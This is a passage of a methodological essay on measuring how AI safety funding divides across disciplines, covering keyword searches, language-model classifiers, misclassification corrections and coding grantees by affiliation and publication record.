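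Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy funded much of its technical field-building, including ARENA in 2025, under the capacity-building heading. Including that money would have raised field-building's share and lowered the share of evaluations.

The share of evaluation grants depends heavily on the total used. Coefficient Giving later put its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million. The $19 million of evaluation grants would be 11 per cent of that total, compared with 68 per cent of Barnes's. Coefficient Giving's figure has a wider scope, so the gap between the two totals doesn't measure Barnes's error.

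Barnes also divided the grants into "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer now, and "investment", which pays off later. Barnes counted evaluations as investment and concluded that very few grants were directly about making systems safe. The employee disagreed, arguing that evidence of what models can do makes people more willing to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones. A second coder wouldn't have settled this dispute, because anyone who followed Barnes's rule would also have put evaluations under investment. Kappa would have been high even though the rule depends on a contested view of how evaluations reduce risk.

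All of these shares are by research agenda. Most of the research categories are mainly computer science, like the areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, so the shift towards evaluations could have happened without any change in the mix of disciplines. Because Barnes removed the policy grants before calculating the shares, lawyers and political scientists were unlikely to be counted.

### Minimum and maximum shares

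The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant list has even less text. The fund recommended $34.33 million in that round, nearly all of it for general support, so one analyst looked at the websites of the 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two cause areas. The analyst considered only work from the past two years because several organisations had recently moved into AI.

The analyst assigned some organisations to two cause areas, so they calculated a minimum and a maximum total for each area. The minimum includes only organisations that clearly work mainly or entirely in that area. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that has it as one of two areas. AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, or 82 to 89 per cent of the money. Biosecurity received between $2.3 million and $2.9 million.

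The four minimums (AI, biosecurity, other global catastrophic risks and "various") add up to $31.8 million, which leaves $2.46 million of the total for organisations with two areas. AI's minimum and maximum also differ by $2.46 million, so AI must be one of the two areas for every such organisation. As a best guess, the analyst took the midpoint of each range. This amounts to splitting each two-area organisation's money equally between its areas, so the midpoints add up to the total.

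The analyst expected corrections to change each category by at most a few per cent, which seems reasonable for AI. The analyst also had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied, with more money for reducing the risk of nuclear war, for example, but this is weaker evidence because nobody had coded those rounds in the same depth.

The method would suit disciplines because it shows the uncertainty that a single code would hide. Suppose a coder had only the names and amounts in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Two organisations have "legal" in their names: Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology ($150,000) and Stichting Legal Safety Lab ($101,000). Seven more, which received $5.42 million between them, have "governance" or "policy" in theirs. Their staff might be lawyers, political scientists or both. The Agent Foundations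 Field Network, which has two entries worth $244,000, and the $85,000 Mathematical Metaphysics Institute could both count as mathematics or philosophy.

| Discipline | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $251,000 (0.7%) | $5.67 million (16.5%) |
| Political science | $0 | $5.42 million (15.8%) |
| Mathematics | $0 | $329,000 (1.0%) |
| Philosophy | $0 | $329,000 (1.0%) |

The ranges for law and political science are so wide that names alone are not enough. Reading the websites would narrow the ranges. Taking the midpoint is no substitute. The midpoint for law, 8.6 per cent, assumes that half of every governance organisation's money goes to legal work, and nothing on the list supports that.

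The midpoints also add up to more than the total when an organisation has more than two possible disciplines. If it has k possible disciplines and none is certain, half its money goes into each discipline's midpoint, so its money is counted k/2 times. A coder who allowed all four possible disciplines for agent foundations would count that money twice. Splitting the money equally among the possible disciplines avoids this.

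The true figures could also be higher than the maximums in the table, which leave out any organisation that does legal or philosophical work under a name that doesn't indicate it. Some names don't indicate any discipline. For example, the fund recommended $1.28 million for four research programmes that the list identifies only by the researcher's name, such as "research led by John Wentworth".

About $9.7 million of this round's total is matching pledges, which the fund pays only if other donors contribute. For one research organisation, Principles of Intelligence, the pledge makes up $994,000 of a $1,014,000 recommendation. Shares calculated from this round therefore describe what the fund recommended, and could differ from the shares of what it finally pays.

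### Searching by keyword

Reading every entry takes time, so some analysts search for keywords and read only the matching entries. The search's precision is the share of grants it finds that belong to the category, and its recall is the share of grants in the category that it finds. Broader search terms usually raise recall but lower precision.

Herzog, Naik and Khan (2021), in *AIMS Philanthropy Project*, faced this trade-off when they measured philanthropic funding for AI, machine learning and data science. In GuideStar, a database of American nonprofits, 9,094 organisations matched both "machine" and "learning", and 272,385 matched either word. After sorting through the results for all three subjects, they kept 188 organisations.

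Some false matches probably survived the sorting. The $2.22 billion total from articles in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* includes $300 million (14 per cent) from the Knight Foundation for local journalism, presumably because an article about that gift contained the search terms.

Even a precise medical term can bring in a lot of irrelevant grants. The database search for the study of blood clots returned 2,250 NIH grants. The researchers excluded 120, mostly because another agency had funded them, and a language model classified only 52 per cent of the rest as being about blood clots. The joint kappa for the model and the two human reviewers was 0.71, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but many of the matches were clearly irrelevant.

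Low precision takes time to correct, but a careful reader can remove the false matches. Low recall is worse because the reader never sees the missing grants. For example, Open Philanthropy's AI focus area contained $128.0 million in grants, but Herzog and her colleagues found about $39 million more in its other areas. They searched organisation names and project descriptions, then added grants by hand after reading organisations' websites. Of the $39 million, $13.9 million was in global catastrophic risks, $6.0 million in scientific research and $4.6 million in biosecurity.

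If all $167 million were AI safety funding, a tally of the AI focus area alone would have a recall of 77 per cent by dollars. But the study covered AI and data science of any kind, including $2.9 million for land use reform and $0.8 million for farm animal welfare, which probably went to using the technology rather than making it safe. If the only AI safety grants outside the AI focus area were those under global catastrophic risks, recall would be 90 per cent. The true recall can't be determined from the study because no one coded the grants outside that area for safety.

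A search in 2026 had much lower recall. In April, Sophie Kim argued that donors should give to political advocacy instead of AI safety research. To support this, Kim searched for the word "policy" in Coefficient Giving's list of 158 grants made by its Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025. The search found three grants, which went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a policy fellowship run by Training for Good.

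A commenter then named five more policy grants from 2025, each above $1 million. They went to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The search had therefore found at most three of eight, a recall of 38 per cent, and the commenter thought there might be others. A strict coder might not count journalism as policy, and leaving out the Tarbell Center would raise the maximum recall to 43 per cent. Kim agreed that the method wasn't robust and explained that the main aim had been to find groups that can lobby without limit, which none of the five appeared to be.

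The correction matters less to Kim's argument than to an estimate of how much policy work the fund supports. Eight grants are still only 5 per cent of 158, but the five that Kim missed were worth more than $5 million in total, so leaving them out would badly understate the money for policy.

Adding "governance" to the search would have caught two of the five it missed. No obvious keyword would catch the Center for a New American Security, whose name doesn't describe what it does. A list of 158 grants is short enough to read in full. For a longer list, an analyst can estimate recall by reading a random sample of the grants the search did not find.

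Searching for the names of disciplines would probably do even worse. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of organisations, a search for "law" misses both organisations with "legal" in their names, and searches for "philosophy", "mathematics", "political science" and "computer science" return nothing.

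## Grant descriptions coded by software

A search for "policy" misses a grant to the Center for a New American Security if the word isn't in the entry. A classifier, which is software that assigns each text to a category, is more likely to catch it because it uses the whole entry and whatever it learned about the organisation in training. It can also classify thousands of grants for little money. But even a low error rate produces many mistakes over thousands of grants, and for a discipline as small as philosophy, the grants wrongly assigned to it can outnumber those assigned correctly.

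### From description to code

Some classifiers are trained on grants that people have already coded. Others are general-purpose language models that are given written instructions, called a prompt, along with the text of each grant. The prompt serves as a codebook and needs the same care.

In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they prompted GPT-4 to sort 8,715 education awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) into theoretical, practical and balanced projects. These categories describe a project's aims rather than its discipline, but the steps for coding disciplines would be the same.

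The input was each award's title and abstract. Gao and colleagues excluded 73 awards before coding because 41 had no abstract, 19 had fewer than 40 words of substance, and 13 had only administrative text. Most entries in AI safety grant lists would also be excluded because they have fewer than 40 words of substance.

The prompt defined each category in a sentence or two and included a fourth, "unclear", for abstracts with too little information. It also had rules against judging by single words, so "framework" or "theory" alone didn't make a project theoretical. A prompt for disciplines would need a similar rule for "governance", because the word appears in the description of Mukobi's technical grant. For each award, GPT-4 returned a label, a confidence score, a one-sentence reason and a supporting phrase from the text, which made its answers easier to check.

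In the first trial batch of 240 awards, GPT-4 wrongly labelled 38 projects (16 per cent) as "balanced" because their abstracts mixed theoretical and practical vocabulary. Gao and colleagues rewrote the prompt to require an explicit link between theory and practice, and the rate of this error fell to 7 per cent in the next batch.

After one more revision, they ran the prompt on every award. They kept the 7,681 labels with a confidence of at least 0.80 and put the other 961 awards through a stricter prompt. That left 280 awards for people to code, 28 of which had too little information to code. Abstracts under 100 words needed extra review more often (19 per cent) than longer ones (9 per cent).

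Two experts coded 600 of the finished awards without seeing GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 matched the experts' final label on 87 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.80. Its recall was 94 per cent for practical projects but only 76 per cent for balanced ones, because it mislabelled many of those as one of the two purer types. In a tally of disciplines, the projects most at risk of being mislabelled would be those that combine two fields, such as law and computer science.

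### Systems that already code grants

Candid runs the largest system, coding about three million grants a year, worth more than $180 billion, with its Philanthropy Classification System. Since November 2025 anyone, including companies, has been free to use and adapt the classification, as Ward (2025) explains in *Why Candid’s Philanthropy Classification System is now open to all*. The classification describes a grant by its subject, the population it serves, the support strategy, the type of transaction and the type of organisation. None of these is a discipline, though subject comes closest.

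Candid's software first looks for phrases that match a code, so "For general support" gets the general support code. A machine learning model, trained on grants that Candid's staff had coded, then adds codes based on the title, the description and the funder's programme area. Staff also review grants of $250,000 or more from 1,000 of the largest American funders. They review about 25,000 grants a year, under 1 per cent of the grants but about 15 per cent of the money, which makes sense if the aim is to measure dollars. Candid's fact sheet gives no accuracy figure for any of these steps.

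An early version of the model had a social bias, which Hollander (2024) describes in *Doing good with AI tools*. When a description mentioned people on low incomes, the model often added the code "People of African Descent" as well. It also associated people of Latin American descent with incarcerated people. Hollander, who manages data science at Candid, attributes this to the model overemphasising some training records. Candid corrected the data and changed how it sampled them.

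The same mechanism could distort a count of disciplines without anyone finding the result offensive. If nearly all the grants in the training data that mention "alignment" went to computer scientists, the model would probably code a philosopher's alignment grant as computer science. Checking overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would be right about most alignment grants.

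Tan's *SOURCE*, a database from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, covers 1.6 million grants to colleges and universities. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tagged each grant using only the funder's statement of its purpose. Each grant can have several of the ten tags. A scholarship for nursing students, for example, counts as science, financial aid and professional education. The model agreed with a human auditor in more than 90 per cent of cases in pilot samples. That is encouraging, but the tags are far too broad for classifying AI safety grants by discipline, because computer science and biology share one tag and the humanities, arts and social sciences share another.

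The main example in AI safety is Manifund's *Trace*, in which AI assigns the cause-area tags. Manifund warns that these tags may be wrong but gives no error rate.

Anyone could measure the error, since Manifund lets people download and reuse the data freely. If a reader checked a random 200 of the grants with an AI safety tag and found ten that didn't belong, the error rate would be 5 per cent, give or take 3 points. The reader would also have to check grants with other tags to find any AI safety grants that the software misfiled.

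*Artificial Intuition* (Sakhrani, Pervez and colleagues, 2024) tried to sort 1,230 abstracts of NASA awards to small businesses, which averaged about 450 words. The software extracted keywords, had a small language model (Mistral 7B) explain each one in context, and grouped the results into 15 topics such as "Thermal Protection Systems". It then matched each abstract to the nearest topics. A NASA expert labelled 100 abstracts by hand for comparison. At the strictest setting, precision and recall were both 0.56. Loosening it raised recall to 0.91 but cut precision to 0.15. These systems have improved quickly, so results from a small model in 2024 are weak evidence of how well current ones perform.

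### Tests on fields of research

None of those systems assigns academic fields. Shahi and Hummel (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization*, tested four open models from 2024 on that task, but with papers instead of grants. The models assigned each of 59,344 papers to one of five broad fields, using only its title and abstract. Llama 3.1 scored highest, with 82 per cent correct when the prompt included the list of fields and an example. Without them, its best score was 62 per cent. BERT, an older kind of language model, scored 74 per cent.

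Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the gap between the two prompts. In one example from the shorter prompt, the model returned "Social Science" where the scheme has "Social and Behavioral Sciences". A model that doesn't have the list will generate its own headings, which an analyst then has to match to those in the scheme.

The 82 per cent figure probably overstates accuracy somewhat, since it is the best result from 40 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting. Llama's accuracy with the longer prompt ranged from 34 to 82 per cent depending only on the randomness setting, and the low-randomness settings did worst. That is odd for a classification task and makes comparisons with other models unreliable. More importantly for AI safety, the scheme puts computer science and mathematics in the same broad field, so the test never required the models to tell them apart.

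The review *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* found that language models did better with broad disciplines than with fine distinctions or individual documents.

The evidence collected in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) suggests that a share for all the social sciences is more reliable than one for law alone, and that both are more reliable than the code on any particular grant.

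Another option is to copy codes from similar documents. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) explains that Dimensions, a research database, gives each publication up to two of the Australian and New Zealand fields by running a classifier on its title and abstract. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) copies Dimensions' codes to grant proposals that have none. Software converts each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the funded grant with the most similar numbers, and gives the proposal that grant's field, which is one of 22. This needs no prompt, but the comparison set must include grants from every discipline, because no proposal could be coded as philosophy if the set had no philosophy grants.

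### One line of text

Public research funders usually publish an abstract for each grant, but many foundations don't. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) found long descriptions for 96 per cent of NIH projects, but for only 21 per cent of grants from the Gates Foundation and 26 per cent of those from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Both foundations publish one sentence on the purpose of each grant. Wellcome, a British foundation, had long descriptions for 86 per cent of its grants, so foundations' records aren't always short.

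Some descriptions contain nothing to classify. Tan (2026) reports in *Introducing SOURCE* that about 40 per cent of the dollars in the database went to grants whose descriptions name no specific purpose. The Mellon Foundation describes each grant in detail, while the Charles Koch Foundation describes nearly all of its grants as "educational programs" or "general operating support". A tally of topics would therefore represent Mellon's interests much better than Koch's. AI safety has the same imbalance between the Long-Term Future Fund's grants with project summaries and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for general support.

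*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) reports the most thorough test of software on such records. It covers $126.4 billion in grants from American foundations and charities to universities, with 121,070 different descriptions of purpose. Three language models classified each description by activity (research, not research or unclear) rather than by discipline, and they disagreed on 20 per cent of them.

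Human readers did no better than the software. Three readers coded a sample of 651 descriptions with the same codebook, and all three chose the same label for only half of them. When Koomullil reduced the labels to research and not research, pairs of readers agreed on 82 to 87 per cent of descriptions, and each language model matched the readers' final, agreed answer on 86 to 89 per cent. A better model probably wouldn't help much here, because the descriptions are so ambiguous.

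Agreement among several models is a less reliable sign of accuracy than it seems. All three models were wrong on 3.8 per cent of the sample, compared with the 0.2 per cent that Koomullil would expect if their errors were independent. When grants share a description, one mistake can also affect all of them. The single word "Education" is the whole description for 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so one wrong label there would outweigh thousands of correct ones.

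When the description is uninformative, a model may rely on names, which sometimes works well. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used a language model to assign fields to publications from only the name of the journal or conference, and a manual check of a random sample found the labels accurate. Journals tend to have names that state their subject and to publish only on that subject, but grantees often have uninformative names and work in several fields. If a grant to FAR AI were described only as "General support", a model would probably label it computer science, even if the money was for the Safe AI Forum. It would also do worse with new organisations such as Resolution, which may not appear in its training data.

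An analyst can test for this by running the model with and without the names. When Koomullil removed the funder, recipient, year and amount, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same label to 79 per cent of descriptions and GPT-5 mini to 94 per cent. Gemini's agreement with the human readers rose from 56 to 62 per cent. The names evidently weren't helping, but the codebook had instructed the models to judge the description alone. Names would probably matter more when coding disciplines, because a recipient's name is a better clue to its field than to whether a particular grant is for research.

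For a tally of disciplines, I would not mix the two kinds of evidence in one code.

 A safer design gives the model only the description, lets it answer "can't tell", and leaves the recipient's field for a separate column.

### When the field is rare

Language models tend to do worse on rare categories. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), models assigned experts' codes to scientific articles and did better on common codes such as "New Finding" than on rarer ones such as "Refutation". Small fields are also hard to measure accurately, even with a classifier that has low error rates.

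Suppose that 2 per cent of 1,000 grants are philosophy, and that the classifier finds 80 per cent of these but wrongly labels 3 per cent of the rest as philosophy.

| | Really philosophy | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: philosophy | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| Classifier: something else | 4 | 951 | 955 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tally would put philosophy at about 4.5 per cent, more than twice its true share, and only 16 of the 45 grants under that heading would belong there. Yet the classifier is right about 97 per cent of all grants. (One that never chose philosophy would be right about 98 per cent.)

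The same error rates would make a large field look smaller. A discipline with 80 per cent of the grants would appear to have only 65 per cent, because the classifier would miss far more of its grants than it wrongly added. At these rates, the tally is accurate only for a field with a true share of 13 per cent. It moves every other share towards that figure, which makes a portfolio look more varied than it is.

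If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction. It comes from medical screening, and *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) traces it to papers by Levy and Kass in 1970 and Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Let π be the true share, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of other grants that the classifier wrongly adds. The observed share p is then

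p = rπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for the true share gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example this is (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2 per cent, as it should be.

The correction is very sensitive to f when the field is small. An assumed f of 2 per cent gives a corrected share of 3.3 per cent, while 4 per cent gives 0.7 per cent. At 5 per cent the corrected share is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes will happen whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate.

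Measuring f and r precisely enough takes a lot of hand coding. A random sample of 300 grants would include only about six in philosophy. If the classifier found five of the six, its true recall could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. The false-positive rate is only slightly easier to measure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The estimate of GPT-5.4's false-positive rate, 3.2 per cent, came from three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 9 per cent. To reflect this uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data and varying error rates.

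The formula also assumes that error rates are the same throughout the data. This is doubtful for AI safety grants, because Open Philanthropy's newer entries lack the summaries that most older ones have. A classifier tested on the older entries would probably do worse on the newer ones, so a change in record-keeping could appear in the corrected figures as a change in disciplines.

The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the tally. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of software that checks AI agents for faults, measured a recall of about 0.2 for types of fault but used it to estimate the share of individual replies with a fault. It therefore treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. In those figures, a reported rate of 10 per cent could mean a true rate of anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent, which shows how little a classifier with low recall can establish. The need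 for matching units also means that error rates per grant can't correct a share of dollars, since a mistake about one $5 million grant matters more than a hundred mistakes about $3,000 grants.

Often it is better to check the classifier's answers by category. For *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), three authors read 150 abstracts that a language model had classified as biology and 150 that it had classified as something else. Sampling this way doesn't measure recall directly, but it does show what fraction of each pile is really biology, and that is enough to estimate the total:

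true share = (share the classifier accepts × fraction of those that belong) + (share it rejects × fraction of those that belong)

In the philosophy example, an analyst could read all 45 grants that the classifier accepted and keep the 16 that belong. The four it missed are harder to find. If the analyst read 200 of the 955 rejected grants and found no philosophy, there could still be up to about 14 philosophy grants among the 955, so the true share would be between 1.6 and 3 per cent. The formula would give a much wider range for a similar amount of reading. The analyst would also know which grants are philosophy and could add up their funding.

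GPT-4 and the human reviewers who helped it labelled 48.0 per cent of the education projects practical and 24.1 per cent balanced. Using the method to adjust those shares for what the experts found in the 600 awards they checked gives about 44.9 and 27.4 per cent. The shares can therefore be wrong by about three percentage points even when the agreement rate is 87 per cent. An error of that size would be larger than philosophy's entire share in the example.

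Koomullil used a more elaborate version to estimate dollar amounts, with a sample that favoured the descriptions covering the most money. Eight sets of machine predictions put research funding at $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion before correction, and agreed to within $0.4 billion after it. But the corrected total moved by $3.93 billion depending on which of the three people's labels Koomullil used. Disagreement among the human coders mattered far more than the choice of software, so an analyst with limited time should probably work on the codebook before comparing models.

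## Grantees' affiliations and training

A grant described only as "General support" usually still names its recipient, so analysts can look the recipient up. They do this at several levels of detail, from the type of organisation to the fields of a researcher's earlier papers. The finer levels take more work but better indicate which methods a person knows.

### From organisations to researchers

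The type of organisation is the easiest thing to record and the least informative. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, lists 11 grantees that share more than $5 million, along with their project titles. One grantee is the California Institute of Technology, for a project on detecting biological threats. Coding the institute as a university doesn't show whether biologists or computer scientists are doing the work.

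Surveys have good reason to ask about employer and expertise separately. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities for AI reliability and security, most participants worked at universities and non-profits. Their expertise leaned strongly toward machine learning and computer science, which readers couldn't have guessed from the types of employer alone.

Sorting organisations by what they mainly do is slightly more useful. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical share fell from 75 to 55 per cent. These figures are for people rather than grants, and "non-technical" groups lawyers, philosophers and campaigners together. The author also admitted missing some organisations that a reader listed.

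Lists of organisations are more useful for finding work on a topic than for identifying its discipline. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used 35 labs and a set of named researchers to extend a collection of AI safety papers. The labs include the Centre for the Governance of AI as well as Google Research and Meta, so readers can infer little about the methods an organisation's staff use from its presence on the list.

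A university department is the first level that corresponds to a discipline, and it can settle how to code a grant whose title is ambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant for "Mechanism and information design for alignment and control". Economics is clearly the right code, though a coder might take the title for computer science. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who lead the project, hold chairs in economics at Yale and MIT, and they are applying the economic theory of incentives and information to AI systems.

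A researcher's department changes when they move, which is why the code for Mukobi's grant depended on the month in which the coder checked. A degree doesn't change with a move, but it can be decades out of date. The fields of a researcher's earlier papers are more current, and software can collect them for thousands of people at once.

### The fields of earlier papers

The largest study of this kind is *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, by the political scientists Dror Markus and Fabrizio Gilardi and the computational linguist Daria Stetsenko. They collected papers from 2014 to 2024 in four sections of arXiv, a public repository of research papers: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society. After removing duplicates, they had 101,919 papers.

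They retrieved every author's publication history from Semantic Scholar, a research database that assigns each publication a field of study. They grouped the fields under three headings: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. They labelled each author with the two most frequent headings among their earlier publications, or with only one if it covered at least 90 per cent of those publications.

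Markus and colleagues then used the labels to determine each team's type. They also trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-coded sentences to detect "societal" content, meaning ethical values such as fairness and safety or public issues such as health and misinformation.

| Type of team | Authors' labels | Average share of sentences that are societal |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | Every author has only the computer science label | 7.8% |
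| With social sciences or humanities | At least one author has that label, and none has the natural science label | 20.9% |
| With natural sciences or medicine | At least one author has that label, and none has the social science label | 13.2% |
| Fully interdisciplinary | All three labels are present | 12.5% |

Under these rules, a single author with 85 per cent of papers in computer science and 15 per cent in sociology counts as an interdisciplinary team, and so does a group of philosophers with no computer scientist among them. Philosophy, law and political science share a heading, so the method can't separate the disciplines people most often ask about in AI safety. Mathematics doesn't fit clearly under any of the three headings.

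The 90 per cent rule also works poorly for people with short records. Someone with nine earlier papers, one of them outside computer science, is at 89 per cent and gets two labels, but one more computer science paper would bring them to 90 per cent and leave them with one label. Many AI safety grants go to people early in their careers, so a single paper outside their main field would often determine how they are coded.

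Large teams are also more likely to look interdisciplinary. If each author in computer science had a 5 per cent chance of having a second label, 86 per cent of three-person teams would count as computer science only, compared with 66 per cent of eight-person teams. An analyst who applied the rule to grants would find more interdisciplinary work in big projects even if their members were no more varied.

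### The shrinking part of social scientists and humanists

Teams with social scientists or humanists were the most likely to ask a societal research question, doing so in 35 per cent of their papers, compared with 8 per cent for teams made up only of computer scientists. But their share of all societal sentences fell from 25.7 per cent in 2014 to 3.8 per cent in 2024, and their share of all papers with a societal research question fell from 28.5 to 5.8 per cent. Over the same decade, the share of societal sentences written by teams of computer scientists rose from 49.0 to 71.2 per cent.

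The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the 3.8 per cent excludes fully interdisciplinary teams, which also include social scientists or humanists. The two remaining types of team together wrote 25.3 per cent of the societal sentences in 2014 and 25.0 per cent in 2024. If fully interdisciplinary teams wrote all of those sentences, the share from teams with any social scientist or humanist would be 51.0 per cent in 2014 and 28.8 per cent in 2024. That is still a large drop, but proportionally much smaller than the one from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent.

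The paper's text also says that interdisciplinary teams made up a stable 75 per cent or so of the total, but the caption of its chart says that teams made up only of computer scientists consistently wrote most of the papers. The caption must be right, because at the average rates in the table, computer scientists' teams with a quarter of the papers would have written only about a sixth of the societal sentences, far below 71 per cent.

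Markus and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the 90 per cent threshold by trying 80 and 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, teams with social scientists or humanists still had the most societal content, with an average of 15.8 per cent of sentences against 7.2 per cent for teams of computer scientists alone. In a regression that controlled for year, subfield, team size and article length, the gap between these two types of team was 5.6 percentage points at the original threshold, 2.7 at 80 per cent and 2.6 at 75. They call this variation minor, but the estimate more than halved, so only the direction of the finding is robust.

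The paper also says that, in these checks, lowering the threshold makes more teams interdisciplinary, but its own rule implies the opposite. An author with 80 per cent of papers in computer science has two labels at the 90 per cent threshold but only one at 75. Yet the averages fell for both types of team, as one would expect if mildly mixed teams had moved out of the computer science group and diluted the other. The code may therefore apply the threshold differently from the written rule, and anyone reusing the method should check the code first.

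These findings cover AI research in general. The societal topics include hate speech and medical imaging, most of the papers have nothing to do with AI safety, and the dataset doesn't record who funded them. The fall to 3.8 per cent is therefore not evidence that safety funders have stopped supporting social scientists. An analyst could apply the procedure to a grant portfolio, but would need the name of every funded researcher, and many grant lists don't include names.

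### Asking researchers what they do

An alternative is to let researchers classify themselves. *Studying People to Study AI* asked 93 experts in AI safety and ethics to choose a primary area from four:

- Technical: model training and evaluation, AI safety and alignment, interpretability, and proofs.
- Normative: philosophy, ethical theory and conceptual work.
- Sociotechnical: psychology, human-computer interaction, the social study of science and technology, other social science, and empirical work on AI ethics.
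- Governance: policy, law and economics.

The technical area mostly lists research agendas, while the other areas mostly list disciplines. A philosopher who works on alignment could choose "technical" because of the topic or "normative" because of the method. Bergemann and Morris would face a similar choice, since economics is listed under governance and alignment under technical.

Of the 93 participants, 32 chose technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. These numbers don't show how the field divides, because the researchers recruited mainly among attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, then looked for people in areas that were short of participants. To find philosophers, for example, they wrote to recent authors in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Only seven participants worked in industry.

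77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one area, so a coder who assigns each of them a single area from a staff page would lose information about most of them. The loss is probably smaller for technical researchers, who reported the least collaboration with other areas.

The study's main subject was why experts in the field do so little research with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Respondents rated lack of time as the most serious barrier, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of access to participants at 1.8. Ratings for lack of funding were highest among governance researchers (2.6) and lowest among technical researchers (2.1), but the differences between areas were not statistically significant.

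Seventeen of the experts also gave interviews, and two of them cited very different research costs. One had planned a neuroscience-based study of people using AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. The other estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. These are individual estimates, and the second presumably leaves out salaries. Still, a field that studies people could receive a fair share of a funder's money through very few grants.

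The study recommends that funders allow for these costs. It also argues that calls framed in technical terms discourage people from writing other proposals, citing the UK institute's Alignment Project as an example. That project's first 60 awards include economics and cognitive science, so the framing didn't keep other disciplines out altogether. But economic theory doesn't need human participants, so the awards to economists don't resolve the complaint about human research.

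### FAR.AI's grant list

FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page is an example of what an analyst can code in practice. It describes four grants from FAR.AI's grant programme, which has $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The page lists a project title, a researcher's name and a university for each grant, with a sentence or so about the work. It does not include departments, degrees, amounts or dates.

The analyst can use the list alone to record four grants to four universities, but has to look up each researcher to find the disciplines. *Dr. Nicholas Tomlin*, a profile from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, covers one of them. UCSB's *Wenbo Guo* and Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr* are similar profiles, and Panda (2025) is a CV.

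| Researcher | University on FAR.AI's list | Post in the profile or CV | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Tomlin | UC Berkeley | Fellow at New York University's Center for Data Science, due to join TTIC in autumn 2026 | Computer science, Berkeley |
| Wenbo Guo | UC Santa Barbara | Assistant professor of computer science | Penn State, field not given |
| Ashwinee Panda | University of Maryland | Postdoctoral researcher, department not given | Princeton, "AI Safety" |
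| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zürich | Assistant professor of computer science | Computer science, Stanford |

Guo and Tramèr are easy to code by department. Tomlin has left the university on the list, so the doctorate is better evidence of discipline than the current post. Coding by first degree would give a different answer, because Tomlin studied mathematics and linguistics at Brown. Panda's CV gives a research agenda instead of a discipline, but it lists papers on the safety training and privacy of language models, so computer science is a safe guess.

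Coding researchers by their earlier papers can cause errors when they share a name. *Wenbo Guo 0002*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, distinguishes the Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara from 13 other authors of that name, including one at an institute of physical education and one at a college of economics and management. In August 2024 the entry listed 31 journal and conference papers. If all 31 counted as computer science and a database wrongly added four papers by the namesake in economics, Guo's record would fall to 89 per cent computer science, and every team Guo joined would count as interdisciplinary under the 90 per cent rule.

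Official profiles also contain mistakes. The Schmidt Sciences profile places ETH Zürich in the USA. This doesn't affect a count by discipline, but it would make a count by country wrong.

All four grants therefore count as computer science, three on good evidence and Panda's by inference. This result can't be converted into a share of funding, because FAR.AI doesn't publish the grant amounts. It also isn't much of a test, since the project descriptions are all about attacking, defending or explaining AI systems and would have given the same answer. FAR.AI considers only researchers whom established experts nominate, which may partly explain why the grantees are so alike.

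### Joint appointments and shared projects

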